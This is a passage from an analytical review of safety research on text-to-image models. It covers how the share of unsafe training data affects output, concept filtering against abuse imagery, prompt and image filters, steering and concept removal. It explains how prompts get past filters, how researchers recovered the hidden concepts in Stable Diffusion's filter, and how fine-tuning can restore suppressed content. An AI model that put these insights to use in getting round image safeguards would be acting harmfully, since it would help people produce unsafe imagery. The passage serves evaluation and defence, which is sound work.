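Prompt understanding could also explain why the ranking reverses between prompt sets. I2P contains many vague prompts that led to unsafe images because early Stable Diffusion made unwanted associations, such as between certain artists and nudity. A model that interprets those prompts better can draw the style without the nudity. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* made its prompts clearer by rewriting them to spell out the risky content, so a model that follows them more closely will draw more of it.

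## Training experiments that vary the unsafe share of the data

Released models differ in many ways besides the share of unsafe images in their training data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich and colleagues isolated the effect of that share by training one model several times, changing only the share, and giving every version the same prompts. The models produced more unsafe images when the data contained more of them, but removing every image labelled unsafe from the original dataset reduced unsafe output by only a fifth.

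### One model, seven datasets

The researchers used PRX, a text-to-image model whose denoising network has 1.2 billion parameters, with the frozen language model T5-Gemma as the text encoder. Their original dataset held 7.94 million captioned AI-generated images. The safety classifier LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 of these, or 1.2%, as unsafe. The researchers made six more datasets by removing the unsafe images, duplicating them or taking smaller samples. They trained each model for 100,000 steps on batches of 256 images, with the same settings and random seed.

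Every model then made one image for each of 10,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmless and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning likely to produce unsafe images. A substantial share came from sites such as Civitai, where people post image models and their output, so the test partly reflects what real users ask for. The table gives the percentage of images that LlavaGuard labelled unsafe.

| Dataset | Images | Unsafe images | Contamination rate | Harmless prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
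|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 7.85 million | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 18.3 | 16.6 |
| Original | 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 22.8 | 20.6 |
| Enriched to 5% | 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 28.2 | 25.5 |
| Enriched to 9.6% | 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 29.2 | 26.4 |
| Random million | 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 23.8 | 21.5 |
| Random 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 26.0 | 23.5 |
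| Million with every unsafe image | 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6 | 1.5 | 29.0 | 26.2 |

The last column is a weighted average of the two before it. For the original dataset:

0.1 × 0.9% + 0.9 × 22.8% = 20.6%

The 20.6% therefore depends on nine in ten prompts being adversarial. If one in ten were adversarial, the same model would score 3.1% (0.9 × 0.9% + 0.1 × 22.8%).

On harmless prompts, the rate of unsafe images stayed near 1% regardless of the unsafe share of the training data. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that contamination is invisible to ordinary users, which slightly overstates the evidence. Each rate is based on 5 to 15 flagged images, so even a doubling from 9 to 18 would not have been statistically significant by the usual threshold. The captions also came from collections of AI-generated images rather than web pages, so the experiment leaves out accidental links like those between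 nationalities and pornography in LAION's alt text.

### Is the effect real?

The researchers used LlavaGuard, which several of them had created, both to select the unsafe training images and to classify the output. A quirk of the classifier could therefore have produced the whole pattern. To check, they ran three other classifiers on the same output. From the filtered to the original dataset, the share of output classified as unsafe rose from 19.3% to 22.9% with ShieldGemma 2, from 9.2% to 12.0% with Stable Diffusion's filter, and from 9.2% to 11.0% with LlamaGuard 3. All four classifiers showed an increase, though the increase with LlamaGuard 3 was less than half of that with LlavaGuard.

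Chance is another possible explanation, since two training runs on identical data can produce different models. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on the original data and five on the filtered data, then tested each with five different generation seeds. The average rate was 21.8% for the original data and 17.7% for the filtered data. All measurements were at least 20.6% for the original data and at most 20.1% for the filtered data.

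These results contain an error. In the grids for both datasets, the first row and the first column contain the same five numbers in the same order, which independent runs would almost never produce. Someone probably copied a row into a column or the reverse. The conclusion still holds without those numbers, because the remaining measurements are all at least 20.8% for the original data and at most 20.1% for the filtered data.

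So contamination causes more unsafe output in this model. The size of the effect is less certain, because the rates for the filtered data ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%.

### A curve that levels off

Going from 0% to 5% contamination added 8.9 percentage points, but going from 5% to 9.6% added only 0.9. Friedrich and colleagues describe this with a Hill curve, a formula for effects that level off:

q(p) = q₀ + E × pⁿ ÷ (kⁿ + pⁿ)

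Here p is the contamination rate and q(p) is the predicted unsafe output rate. The rate at zero contamination, q₀, is 16.6%. The most that contamination can add, E, is 10.6 percentage points. Half of that increase occurs by a contamination rate of k, which is 1.2%. The steepness of the curve is set by n, which is 1.16. At 5% contamination, the formula gives 25.5%, the same as the measured rate.

A close fit means little here because the curve has four adjustable numbers and the experiment has only four contamination rates. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that uncurated web data already has half of its maximum effect, because k matches the original contamination rate, but their original data didn't come from the web. The curve is also too high for the full-size original dataset, predicting 21.9% where the model scored 20.6%, because the two smaller datasets with the same contamination rate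 pull it upwards.

The levelling off is clear in the raw numbers, though duplication may be part of the reason. The researchers had only 96,000 different unsafe images, so they reached unsafe shares of 5% and 9.6% by copying them. Adding hundreds of thousands of new unsafe images might have had a larger effect than adding more copies.

### Proportion or number?

A dataset with a higher share of unsafe images usually also has more of them, so a simple comparison can't show whether the share or the number matters. The seven datasets allow the two to be separated. The original dataset and the "million with every unsafe image" contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, which make up 1.2% of the original and 9.6% of the million. The unsafe output rate was 20.6% for the original and 26.2% for the million. The random million has the same share of unsafe images as the original but an eighth as many,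 and its rate of 21.5% wasn't significantly different from the original's.

According to these results, adding more data helps only if the new data is cleaner than the old. This is evidence against the popular belief that the good entries in a big dataset outweigh the bad ones, a belief Birhane and colleagues had already questioned.

However, the proportion of unsafe images also determines how often they are used during training. Each model processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats (100,000 × 256). This means each picture was used about three times with the original dataset and about 26 times with a million-image dataset. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures therefore accounted for roughly 310,000 of the images processed in the first case and 2.5 million in the second.

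To separate the effect of the unsafe share from that of total exposure to unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for 200,000 steps on data that was 0.6% unsafe. Its unsafe output rate was 18.4% halfway through and 18.8% at the end, so doubling the exposure hardly changed it. Doubling the share to 1.2% added 1.6 points. This supports the share as the cause, but it is a single run, and the extra exposure came only after the model had mostly stopped changing. The researchers therefore limit their claim to a fixed amount of training.

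The absolute number of images still matters for narrow subjects. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that a model needs about 200 to 600 images of a person's face or an artist's style before it can imitate them. Ten pictures of someone probably won't teach a model that person's face, whatever share of the dataset they make up. Even the smallest dataset in *No Safe Dose* had 1,200 unsafe images, and these covered broad categories such as nudity and weapons, which a model can also learn about from related pictures.

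### The "17-fold amplification"

Friedrich and colleagues divide the model's unsafe output rate (20.6%) by the unsafe share of its training data (1.2%) and report that the model amplifies the unsafe content of its data 17-fold. That interpretation is wrong, because the same model trained without any images labelled unsafe still scored 16.6%. Contamination can therefore account for only about 4 of the 20.6 points, or roughly 3.4 points of unsafe output for each point of contamination. The paper's method would also give the filtered model an infinite amplification, since it divides by an unsafe share of zero.

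The ratio also depends on the test prompts. On harmless prompts, 0.9% of the images were unsafe, a lower share than in the training data. If one in ten test prompts were adversarial, the "amplification" would be about 2.6-fold.

Seshadri and colleagues found the same mistake in studies of gender bias, where much of the apparent amplification came from comparing test prompts with differently worded captions. The mismatch is far greater here because the comparison is between mostly adversarial prompts and millions of mostly harmless captions. A fair comparison would measure the unsafe share of training images whose captions resemble the adversarial prompts. *No Safe Dose* cites Seshadri and colleagues but doesn't make this comparison.

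### Why Qu and colleagues found no such link

Among the four released models that Qu and colleagues compared, those trained on data with a larger unsafe share tended to produce slightly less unsafe output. The two results are compatible, because contamination has a small effect compared with the other differences between those models.

The contamination rates of the four training sets ran from 3.46% to 5.80%. Over that range, the Hill curve gives a rough estimate of the effect, rising from about 24.8% to 25.7%, or less than one point. The models' actual unsafe output rates were nearly 12 points apart. Qu and colleagues used a different classifier with different categories, so the curve doesn't strictly apply to their models, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor for the differences in contamination to explain that gap.

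Other features easily outweigh a one-point difference. In *No Safe Dose*, changing the text encoder moved the unsafe output rate by up to 7.6 points, and a short round of extra training moved it by 4 to 10 points. The four released models also had different encoders and designs, so they could rank in almost any order even if contamination raised the rate in each.

The experiment contradicts the claim that unsafe training images are the "root cause" of unsafe output, since in this model they are one cause but not the main one.

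### Which kinds of image respond

Filtering affected some categories far more than others. The table shows each category's share of the unsafe images in the original training data, then the percentage of all generated images that LlavaGuard put in that category at each of three contamination rates.

| Category | Share of unsafe training images | Output at 0% | Output at 1.2% | Output at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
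| Weapons or drugs | 37.5 | 2.92 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Nudity | 27.9 | 2.71 | 4.54 | 5.07 |
| Violence | 14.3 | 4.98 | 5.47 | 7.11 |
| Sexual content | 13.7 | 2.39 | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Hate | 3.2 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Animal cruelty | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.99 |
| Disasters | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Criminal planning | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Nudity and sexual content account for about two thirds of the increase between 0% and 1.2%. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs training images of nudity to depict it, whereas a picture is hateful because of its context, which depends more on the text encoder. They recommend that developers filter most strictly for the categories that are most sensitive to the unsafe share of the data.

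The contrast between categories is less reliable at an unsafe share of 9.6%. The researchers added about 81,000 duplicates from each of the nine categories. The original data had about 36,000 images of weapons or drugs but only about 190 of self-harm. The number of weapons or drugs images therefore roughly tripled, while the number of self-harm images grew more than 400-fold, almost entirely through copies of the same 190 or so pictures. Neither change provides much evidence of what more varied examples would do.

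LlavaGuard's category labels are another problem. In a sample of unsafe images from the filtered model, 11% came from self-harm prompts, yet LlavaGuard put only about 1.4% of that model's unsafe images in the self-harm category. It evidently assigns most of the unsafe images from self-harm prompts to other categories. A weak trend in the self-harm column therefore doesn't prove that the training data has little effect on the images these prompts produce.

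### What remains after filtering

After every image labelled unsafe was removed from the training data, 16.6% of the model's outputs were still unsafe. This residual rate may be because LlavaGuard missed many unsafe images, or because AI-generated pictures affect training in unusual ways. Friedrich and colleagues tested both ideas by training on other filtered datasets.

| Training images | Number | Unsafe output rate (%) |
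|---|---|---|
| AI-generated, none flagged by LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6 |
| AI-generated, none flagged by LlavaGuard, smaller sample | 769,000 | 15.3 |
| AI-generated, none flagged by any of four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6 |
| AI-generated, none flagged by any of four classifiers, smaller sample | 769,000 | 13.8 |
| Web photographs, none flagged by LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | 23.1 |

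The strict filter removed another 14.7% of the images, mostly because LlamaGuard 3 flags so many, but it lowered the residual rate by only three percentage points. Of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, 1.0% were flagged by at least two of the other three classifiers. Friedrich and colleagues call that far too little to explain the residual rate, and it is too little to explain the full 16.6%. But those images could easily account for the three-point drop, since 1.2% contamination added four points in the main experiment. Chance could also explain part of the drop, because the strict filter had one training run at each size, and the average rates for the five runs with LlavaGuard's filter ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%.

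The result for web photographs shows that real photographs, like AI-generated data, can leave a residual rate. It doesn't prove that real photographs are worse, since this dataset was also smaller and had different subjects and captions. The researchers trained no model on web photographs with the unsafe ones left in, so they measured the effect of contamination only for AI-generated pictures. This is the biggest difference between their experiment and training a model on LAION.

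False alarms probably make up some of the residual rate too. Friedrich and colleagues tested the models at intervals during training. After 25,000 steps, LlavaGuard flagged 33.5% of images from one model trained on filtered data and 28.8% from another. By 100,000 steps, both rates had fallen to 15.6%. The early images were probably crude and distorted, and the classifier mistook some of the distortions for injuries or nudity. That seems more likely than the models learning to draw unsafe scenes from safe pictures and then losing the ability. In a later test, the classifier also flagged damaged images. It makes fewer such errors on images from finished models, but probably still makes some.

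### The dispute over the text encoder

The text encoder may also contribute to unsafe images, because it learned from its own unfiltered data before this experiment began. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the model with two other encoders: CLIP and SafeCLIP, the version of CLIP retrained to ignore unsafe content. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) describes that retraining, which pairs each unsafe sentence with a cleaned-up version and trains the encoder to give the unsafe sentence nearly the same numbers that the original CLIP gives the clean one. The retraining also keeps the encoder's treatment of safe sentences close to the original, so that it still works with existing image models.

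| Text encoder | Filtered data (%) | Original data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| CLIP | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6 | 13.0 |

Filtering lowered the rate by 3.4 to 4.1 points with every encoder, so the effect of the training data doesn't depend on the choice of encoder. SafeCLIP lowered the rate more than filtering did. Its rate with the original data was lower than T5-Gemma's with the filtered data. SafeCLIP's safety training reduces the residual rate by 35%, measured against ordinary CLIP. The 42% reduction that Friedrich and colleagues report is measured against T5-Gemma, which is a different type of encoder.

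In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues described the residual rate as "rooted in the text encoder's own pretraining". They retreat from this claim in the current version because of a new test. They averaged the encodings of 400 unsafe prompts, did the same for 400 safe ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the "unsafe direction" in the encoder's output. They then removed that direction from the encoding of each test prompt. The unsafe output rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a change within the margin of error. Removing a random direction gave 15.4%.

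The test shows that no single direction of this kind accounts for the problem, but it doesn't rule out the encoder as a cause, because an encoder can spread a concept over many directions. SafeCLIP's success doesn't show that the encoder is at fault either, since any encoder that represents an unsafe request accurately will help the generator carry it out. SafeCLIP prevents some unsafe images by leaving out part of the request, which doesn't show where the generator learned to draw them.

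Friedrich and colleagues now attribute the residual rate mainly to the image generator's ability to combine safe elements. This is plausible, especially because their categories are so broad. A model trained on images of rivers and streets can draw a flood, and 1.4% of the filtered model's images counted as disasters. But the researchers reached this explanation by ruling out others. They didn't test it directly by removing the elements of an unsafe scene and checking whether the scene disappeared.

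The size of the generator seems to matter little. A version with 3.6 billion parameters scored 16.3% when trained on the filtered data and 19.7% when trained on the original data, almost the same as the smaller model. Size alone therefore probably doesn't explain the rise in unsafe output across the 17 released models.

### Extra training on safe pictures

Developers usually follow the main training with fine-tuning, a shorter round on a small, carefully chosen dataset. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on about 3,100 attractive pictures that none of the four classifiers had flagged, the unsafe output rate rose by 4.0 to 9.6 percentage points.

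The figure rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the filtered model (0% contamination) and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the original (1.2%). The researchers emphasise that the models kept roughly the same order and that the gap between 0% and 9.6% contamination shrank only from 9.8 points to 6.9. But a developer who cleans an ordinary dataset cares about the gap between 0% and 1.2%, which fell from 4.0 points to 1.3, so most of the benefit of cleaning disappeared.

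The fine-tuning was extremely long, at 20,000 steps, or about 1,600 passes over each picture. When the researchers repeated this schedule on other hardware, it ruined the SafeCLIP model's images. Training for 1,000 steps instead gave nearly the same increases, of 8.7 points with T5-Gemma and 9.4 with SafeCLIP, so overlong training can't be the whole explanation. The SafeCLIP model still ended up safer, at 18.6% compared with 24.5%.

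Other models have the same weakness. *SPQR* (2025), a set of tests for altered text-to-image models, reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back unsafe output that developers had suppressed. The paper calls someone who does this without bad intentions an "unintentional attacker".

### Who ran the experiment

Friedrich's employer, Black Forest Labs, supplied some of the computing power, and its FLUX models generated most of the training images. Black Forest Labs (2026) also advertises the safety work it does after training, which it says reduces vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% before release. The company therefore benefits from the message that filtering data isn't enough.

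The results don't look tailored to its interests, though, since the finding that harmless fine-tuning makes models less safe is awkward for any company that fine-tunes its models. The researchers have also released their models, images and safety labels to other researchers on request, so outsiders can check the main claims. The data is a more practical concern, because FLUX and Midjourney pictures already reflect their makers' choices about training and safeguards. The 96,000 unsafe images are therefore probably milder than those in an unfiltered web crawl.

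### Removing children from the training data

Deleting known child abuse images isn't enough, because a model can combine what it learned separately about children and about sex. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated abuse material, lists blocking such combinations as an open problem. Child-safety organisations recommend removing all images of children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow recommendations of this kind.

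Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing children from the data works. They begin with a definition of security, which they borrow from cryptography and set up as a game. A user tries to get a forbidden kind of image from a model, and wins if the model produces one. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

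1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

They measure difficulty as the smallest n that makes this chance at least 95%. With a secure model, a user would need so many attempts, or so much work to alter the model first, that they couldn't succeed in any reasonable time.

The filtering in *No Safe Dose* falls far short of this demanding standard. With the original data, 22.8% of adversarial prompts gave an unsafe image, so a user picking them at random would need 12 attempts for a 95% chance of getting at least one. With the filtered data, 18.3% did, and the user would need 15 attempts. A drop of a fifth in the unsafe output rate matters to a service that handles millions of requests, but three more attempts hardly slow down one determined person.

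The filter must first identify which images show children. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods on images that people had labelled by hand. The best one found 93.9% of the images with children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without. About 7% of the images in one of their datasets show children. If that share held for the 2.32 billion images in LAION-2B-en, the best method would miss nearly 10 million images of children.

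The researchers then trained models with Stable Diffusion's original design on two public datasets of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images, with and without the filter. They could not legally or ethically test for abuse images, so they used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. Like abuse images, these combine a child with something that changes how the child looks. Raters recruited online judged whether each image showed a child wearing glasses.

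Filtering made this image only slightly harder to get. At most 12 attempts with a filtered model gave a 95% chance of success. The children in the images looked about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 without filtering, so the filter had changed what the models learned. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers limited protection when a company keeps its model private, and none when it releases the weights, because people can then retrain the model to restore what the filter removed.

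The experiment is better evidence about imperfect filters than about a model's ability to combine subjects that never appear together in its training data. After filtering, an estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained in the smaller dataset and more than 500,000 in the larger one. Glasses are also an imperfect stand-in for abuse images, as the researchers acknowledge. Abuse images are more complex and might be harder for a model to put together.

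A filter that misses nothing can work much better when the attacker uses only prompts. Creţu and colleagues tried to get Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training, and neither its name nor detailed descriptions worked. They also cite an earlier model by Nichol and colleagues, trained on data without people, whose developers couldn't get it to draw people. These cases suggest that a model can't draw a subject missing from its training data when nothing in the remaining images can substitute for it. "Unsafe" is a much looser category than "person", which may be why removing all the flagged images worked so poorly in *No Safe Dose*.

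### What filtering costs

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering reduced image quality too little to matter. They had each of seven models illustrate 30,000 ordinary captions and compared the results with real photographs using FID, which measures how far two sets of images differ (lower is better). The filtered model scored 28.1 and the original 27.9. The filtered model also scored slightly worse on predicted human preference (−1.226 compared with −1.191). It came last of the seven on both measures, though narrowly.

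A model can get worse at particular subjects even when averages like these barely change. Creţu and colleagues also found few significant changes in a standard quality score after removing children from the training data. But the model trained on the larger dataset had more trouble drawing playgrounds, because most of its playground pictures had contained children. Both filtered models also drew older women when asked for a mother. Friedrich and colleagues report no such check for subjects close to their unsafe categories, such as medical pictures or classical nudes.

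Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, state that training only on safe data reduces quality, because a model also learns useful things from images with unsafe content. Their disagreement with Friedrich and colleagues may be due to how much data a filter removes. Friedrich and colleagues' main filter discarded only 1.2% of their images, and their quality comparison doesn't include the stricter filter, which discarded far more. Instead of discarding images, Sundara Rajan and colleagues train on all of them but direct safe and unsafe knowledge into separate branches of the network, so that a developer can switch off the unsafe branch. They report better images than from training on safe data alone.

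## Tests of filters and of models altered after training

Cleaning the training data reduces unsafe output but doesn't eliminate it, so developers also add safeguards after training. Tests of these safeguards give some evidence of what the model can still draw. A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so any unsafe image that gets past it is one the model could already make. Concept removal does change the weights, but the model may still be able to draw the subject, even if it is harder to make it do so.

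### How a prompt gets past a filter

A jailbreak prompt works if the prompt filter passes it and the generator still turns it into an unsafe image. If the service also has an image filter, that filter has to pass the image too.

Some prompts pass a filter and still produce unsafe images because the filter and the generator are built from different information. A word list contains only spellings. A text classifier learns from sentences labelled safe or unsafe, while the generator learns from captioned images, without safety labels, which words go with which visual features. The classifier can therefore label a phrase safe even though the generator strongly links it to nudity or blood.

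Better training could narrow this gap but not close it, because a prompt filter either blocks or allows each prompt, while the image also depends on random numbers. If a prompt can produce both safe and unsafe images, the filter has to either block some safe ones or let some unsafe ones through.

The gap can also grow when the generator improves. A prompt filter's errors on convoluted 4chan posts would do little harm with Stable Diffusion 3.5, which garbled most of those posts, but would matter with a multimodal language model that can draw them.

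### Word lists and classifiers

Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023), in *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, checked the I2P prompts against a list of 800 words banned by Midjourney. The list would have blocked 34% of the prompts. It concentrated on sexual terms, so it would have blocked sexual prompts at almost four times the rate of hateful ones. It also left out words closely related to some of those it banned.

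The researchers then found roughly 1,000 prompts, about a fifth of I2P, that passed the list and had produced unsafe images at least half the time. False alarms by Q16 probably inflate that number. About a tenth of the prompts concerned public figures, mostly Donald Trump, and produced pictures that were generally safe in themselves but could damage the person's reputation.

The users who wrote the I2P prompts faced no prompt filter, so they had no reason to word them carefully. Someone who knows that a service bans certain words will avoid them, and the list would then block less than 34%.

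Word lists can also look much more effective than this. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested several filters with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the percentage of prompts that still produced at least one risky image in two tries. The table shows the results for three of its 14 categories and the average across all 14.

| Filter | Explicit pornography | Bloody scenes | Weapons and conflict | Average of 14 categories |
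|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 67.6 | 84.6 | 79.0 |
| Word list | 2.1 | 11.6 | 22.2 | 11.9 |
| Text classifier | 1.3 | 26.1 | 11.0 | 17.0 |
| LAION's image detector | 17.2 | 67.0 | 81.6 | 66.2 |
| Q16 image classifier | 83.4 | 18.0 | 36.5 | 51.0 |
| All four together | 0.0 | 11.2 | 18.1 | 8.9 |

The word list did best of the four single filters, but the conditions favoured it because the researchers had written it specifically for these categories and had already reworded the prompts to make the risky content plain. The paper concludes that risky prompts are generally easier to detect than risky images. That fits this test, but it may not hold for the vaguer prompts in I2P.

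LAION's detector blocked most of the pornography but almost none of the blood. This supports the idea that Stable Diffusion 2's developers left most of the gore in their data when they cleaned it with a detector from LAION.

Combining filters helped less than one might hope. Suppose the four filters made their mistakes on bloody scenes independently. Multiplying the share that each one missed gives an expected rate of about 1.2%:

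67.6% × (11.6 ÷ 67.6) × (26.1 ÷ 67.6) × (67.0 ÷ 67.6) × (18.0 ÷ 67.6) ≈ 1.2%

The measured rate was 11.2%, so the filters mostly failed on the same prompts. A fifth filter of a similar kind would probably not help much. For weapons, all four filters together let through more (18.1%) than the text classifier did alone (11.0%). That can't happen if the combination blocks everything that any one filter blocks, so one of the two numbers is probably wrong.

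These results are for straightforward prompts. When the researchers tried five published jailbreak methods, every filter failed against some of them, and the image filters did worst.

### Stable Diffusion's original image filter

The filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 had a much narrower scope than its users assumed. Its developers added it three days before the public release and didn't document it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what the filter did from its code.

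The filter first uses CLIP to turn the finished picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It then compares this embedding with 17 stored ones, each made from a word or phrase for an unwanted concept. The comparison is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a is the embedding of the image, b is the embedding of the concept, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. To get a · b, the program multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. Each concept has its own threshold, and the filter blacks out the image if its similarity to any concept is above that concept's threshold.

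Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this invented example uses two. The concept is at (4, 3), and the threshold is 0.75. An image at (3, 4) has a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, so the filter blocks it. An image at (1, 7) has a similarity of 25 ÷ 35.4, or 0.71, so it passes.

Three more embeddings represent "special care" concepts. When an image is close to one of these, the filter lowers the thresholds for the other 17. If the threshold in the example fell to 0.70, the filter would also block the image at (1, 7).

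The developers had published the 17 embeddings without the words they were made from, to spare users the explicit language. Rando and colleagues ran long lists of candidate words through CLIP and looked for matches with the published embeddings. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came very close on the other two. All 17 were about sex or nudity, and the three special care concepts described children. The filter had no concept for violence or gore, so it let through violent pictures, including ones of children.

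The filter also blocked harmless pictures. The researchers generated 15 images of Donald Trump in swimwear at a pool, and the filter blacked out eight. It blocked none when they put Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman in the same scene. The sample is small, but the difference is hard to explain by chance. Rando and colleagues found that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to the filter's concept for unsafe content, so the filter picked up an odd association that CLIP had learned from its training data. Schramowski and colleagues did not use this filter in their experiments because it raised so many false alarms.

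Rando and colleagues suggest that cleaning the training data would probably prevent unsafe use much better than any output filter. They didn't test this, and later results for sexual images are evidence against it. In the comparison from *Beyond the Safety Tax*, switching on version 1.4's image filter reduced the rate of sexual images more than moving to version 2.1, which was trained on cleaned data. However, the filter loses this advantage if it is switched off.

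### Steering the picture during generation

Safe Latent Diffusion needs no separate classifier. At each denoising step, the program makes a third noise prediction, using a written list of unsafe subjects as the prompt, and steers away from it by adding a term to the ordinary guidance formula:

ε̄ = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z, u) − ε(z, ∅)]

As before, z is the noisy latent, c is the encoded prompt, ∅ is the empty prompt and s is the guidance scale. The encoded list of unsafe subjects is u, and γ is the push away from them. The program works out the factor μ separately for each entry in the latent:

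μ = min(1, S · |ε(z, c) − ε(z, u)|) if ε(z, c) − ε(z, u) < λ, and 0 otherwise

S sets the strength of the steering, and λ is a threshold that decides which entries it affects. (The paper prints "max" where this formula has "min", but its text describes a factor that can't exceed 1, which requires "min".)

In the invented example used earlier to explain guidance, the network predicted noise of 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, and guidance with s = 7 raised this to 0.9. Suppose the prediction for the unsafe list is 0.31, S is 1,000 and λ is 0.01. The difference, 0.3 − 0.31 = −0.01, is below the threshold λ, so steering switches on and μ reaches its cap of 1. Then γ is 0.31 − 0.2 = 0.11, and the result is 0.2 + 7 × (0.1 − 0.11) = 0.13, which leaves the prompt with almost no influence on this entry. If the unsafe prediction were 0.25, the difference of 0.05 would be above the threshold,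 μ would be 0, and the result would stay at 0.9.

At most settings, the program starts steering only after several steps, to preserve the picture's overall composition. It also builds up momentum in entries that it keeps pushing in the same direction. Schramowski and colleagues tested four settings on I2P. The table gives the percentage of images flagged by Q16 or NudeNet and the FID score for ordinary captions (lower is better).

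| Steering | Sexual | Violence | Shocking | All of I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 43 | 52 | 39 | 14.4 |
| Weak | 23 | 36 | 41 | 29 | 15.8 |
| Medium | 14 | 23 | 30 | 19 | 16.9 |
| Strong | 9 | 17 | 20 | 13 | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 6 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 18.8 |

The true reduction may be larger than the fall from 39% to 9%, because the classifiers' false alarms could account for most of the remaining 9%. Negative prompting, a simpler method that replaces the empty prompt in the ordinary guidance formula with the list of unsafe concepts, lowered the rate to 18%.

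Schramowski and colleagues say that steering doesn't harm image quality, although the FID score got worse at every step. They rely more on a survey in which people judged the steered picture at least as good as the original about 63% of the time. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't by itself show that people preferred the steered pictures. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that, in methods of this kind, a long list of unsafe subjects gives an imprecise direction for steering, so gentle steering leaves the unsafe content in and forceful steering damages harmless parts of the picture.

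### Does steering depend on unsafe training data?

Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all unsafe material from the training data, because the network can steer away only from things it can predict. In *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023) tested 11 models on I2P with negative prompting and Semantic Guidance, a close relative of Safe Latent Diffusion. They conclude that training on unsafe data and steering afterwards works better than relying on filtered data alone.

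They also have practical reasons. People disagree about what is unsafe, and standards change. A developer can quickly rewrite a list of unwanted subjects, but has to retrain the model to change what a data filter removed.

These results favour steering over filtering the training data. On the sexual prompts, 29% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were unsafe, compared with 23% from version 2.0, which had the most strictly filtered training data. Steering version 1.4 with Semantic Guidance lowered its rate to 5%.

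But the same experiment undermines the claim that steering needs unsafe training data. If filtering had removed what steering relies on, steering should have worked less well on the filtered models, versions 2.0 and 2.1. Instead, with Semantic Guidance, they scored 4% and 3%, slightly better than version 1.4. Safe Latent Diffusion, at its maximum setting, cut the rate for sexual prompts by 83% in both version 1.4 (from 35% to 6%) and version 2.0 (from 29% to 5%).

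Filtering probably left much of that knowledge behind, since version 2.0 still drew sexual images fairly often and its text encoder had learned from unfiltered data. These results can't show how steering would perform on a model that had learned nothing about sex or nudity. Such a model would also have much less to steer away from. The difficult case is a model that combines safe parts into an unsafe scene, because it might draw the scene without a clear internal representation of the category. Steering the models from *No Safe Dose*, which differ only in their share of unsafe training images, would test this directly.

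Schramowski also co-wrote *No Safe Dose*, which recommends filtering as one of several layers of protection. Friedrich and colleagues write there that filtering lowers the rate of unsafe outputs on adversarial prompts from 28.2% to 18.3%, but the 28.2% comes from a dataset in which they had raised the share of unsafe images to 5%. Compared with their original data, filtering lowered the rate by only 4.5 percentage points.

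Steering seems to reduce unsafe output by more than that, although the tests used different prompts and classifiers. The best argument for filtering is that its effect is built into the weights, whereas anyone running an open model can leave steering out. Developers can use both. In the country experiment, adding steering to version 2.0 cut its average rate of nudity from 12% to 6%, below the 9% for version 1.4 with steering.

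### How concept removal works

Concept removal aims for a lasting change to a model without retraining it from scratch. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) divide the methods into three families. The first builds steering into the weights by fine-tuning the network so that its normal prediction for an unwanted word matches what the original network would predict when steered away from that word. The second weakens the word's link to the picture in the cross-attention layers, where the network combines the encoded prompt with the picture. The third solves an equation for new cross-attention weights that give the unwanted word the same effect as a harmless one and preserve the effects of other words.

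*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports removing 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds on a single graphics processor by solving an equation.

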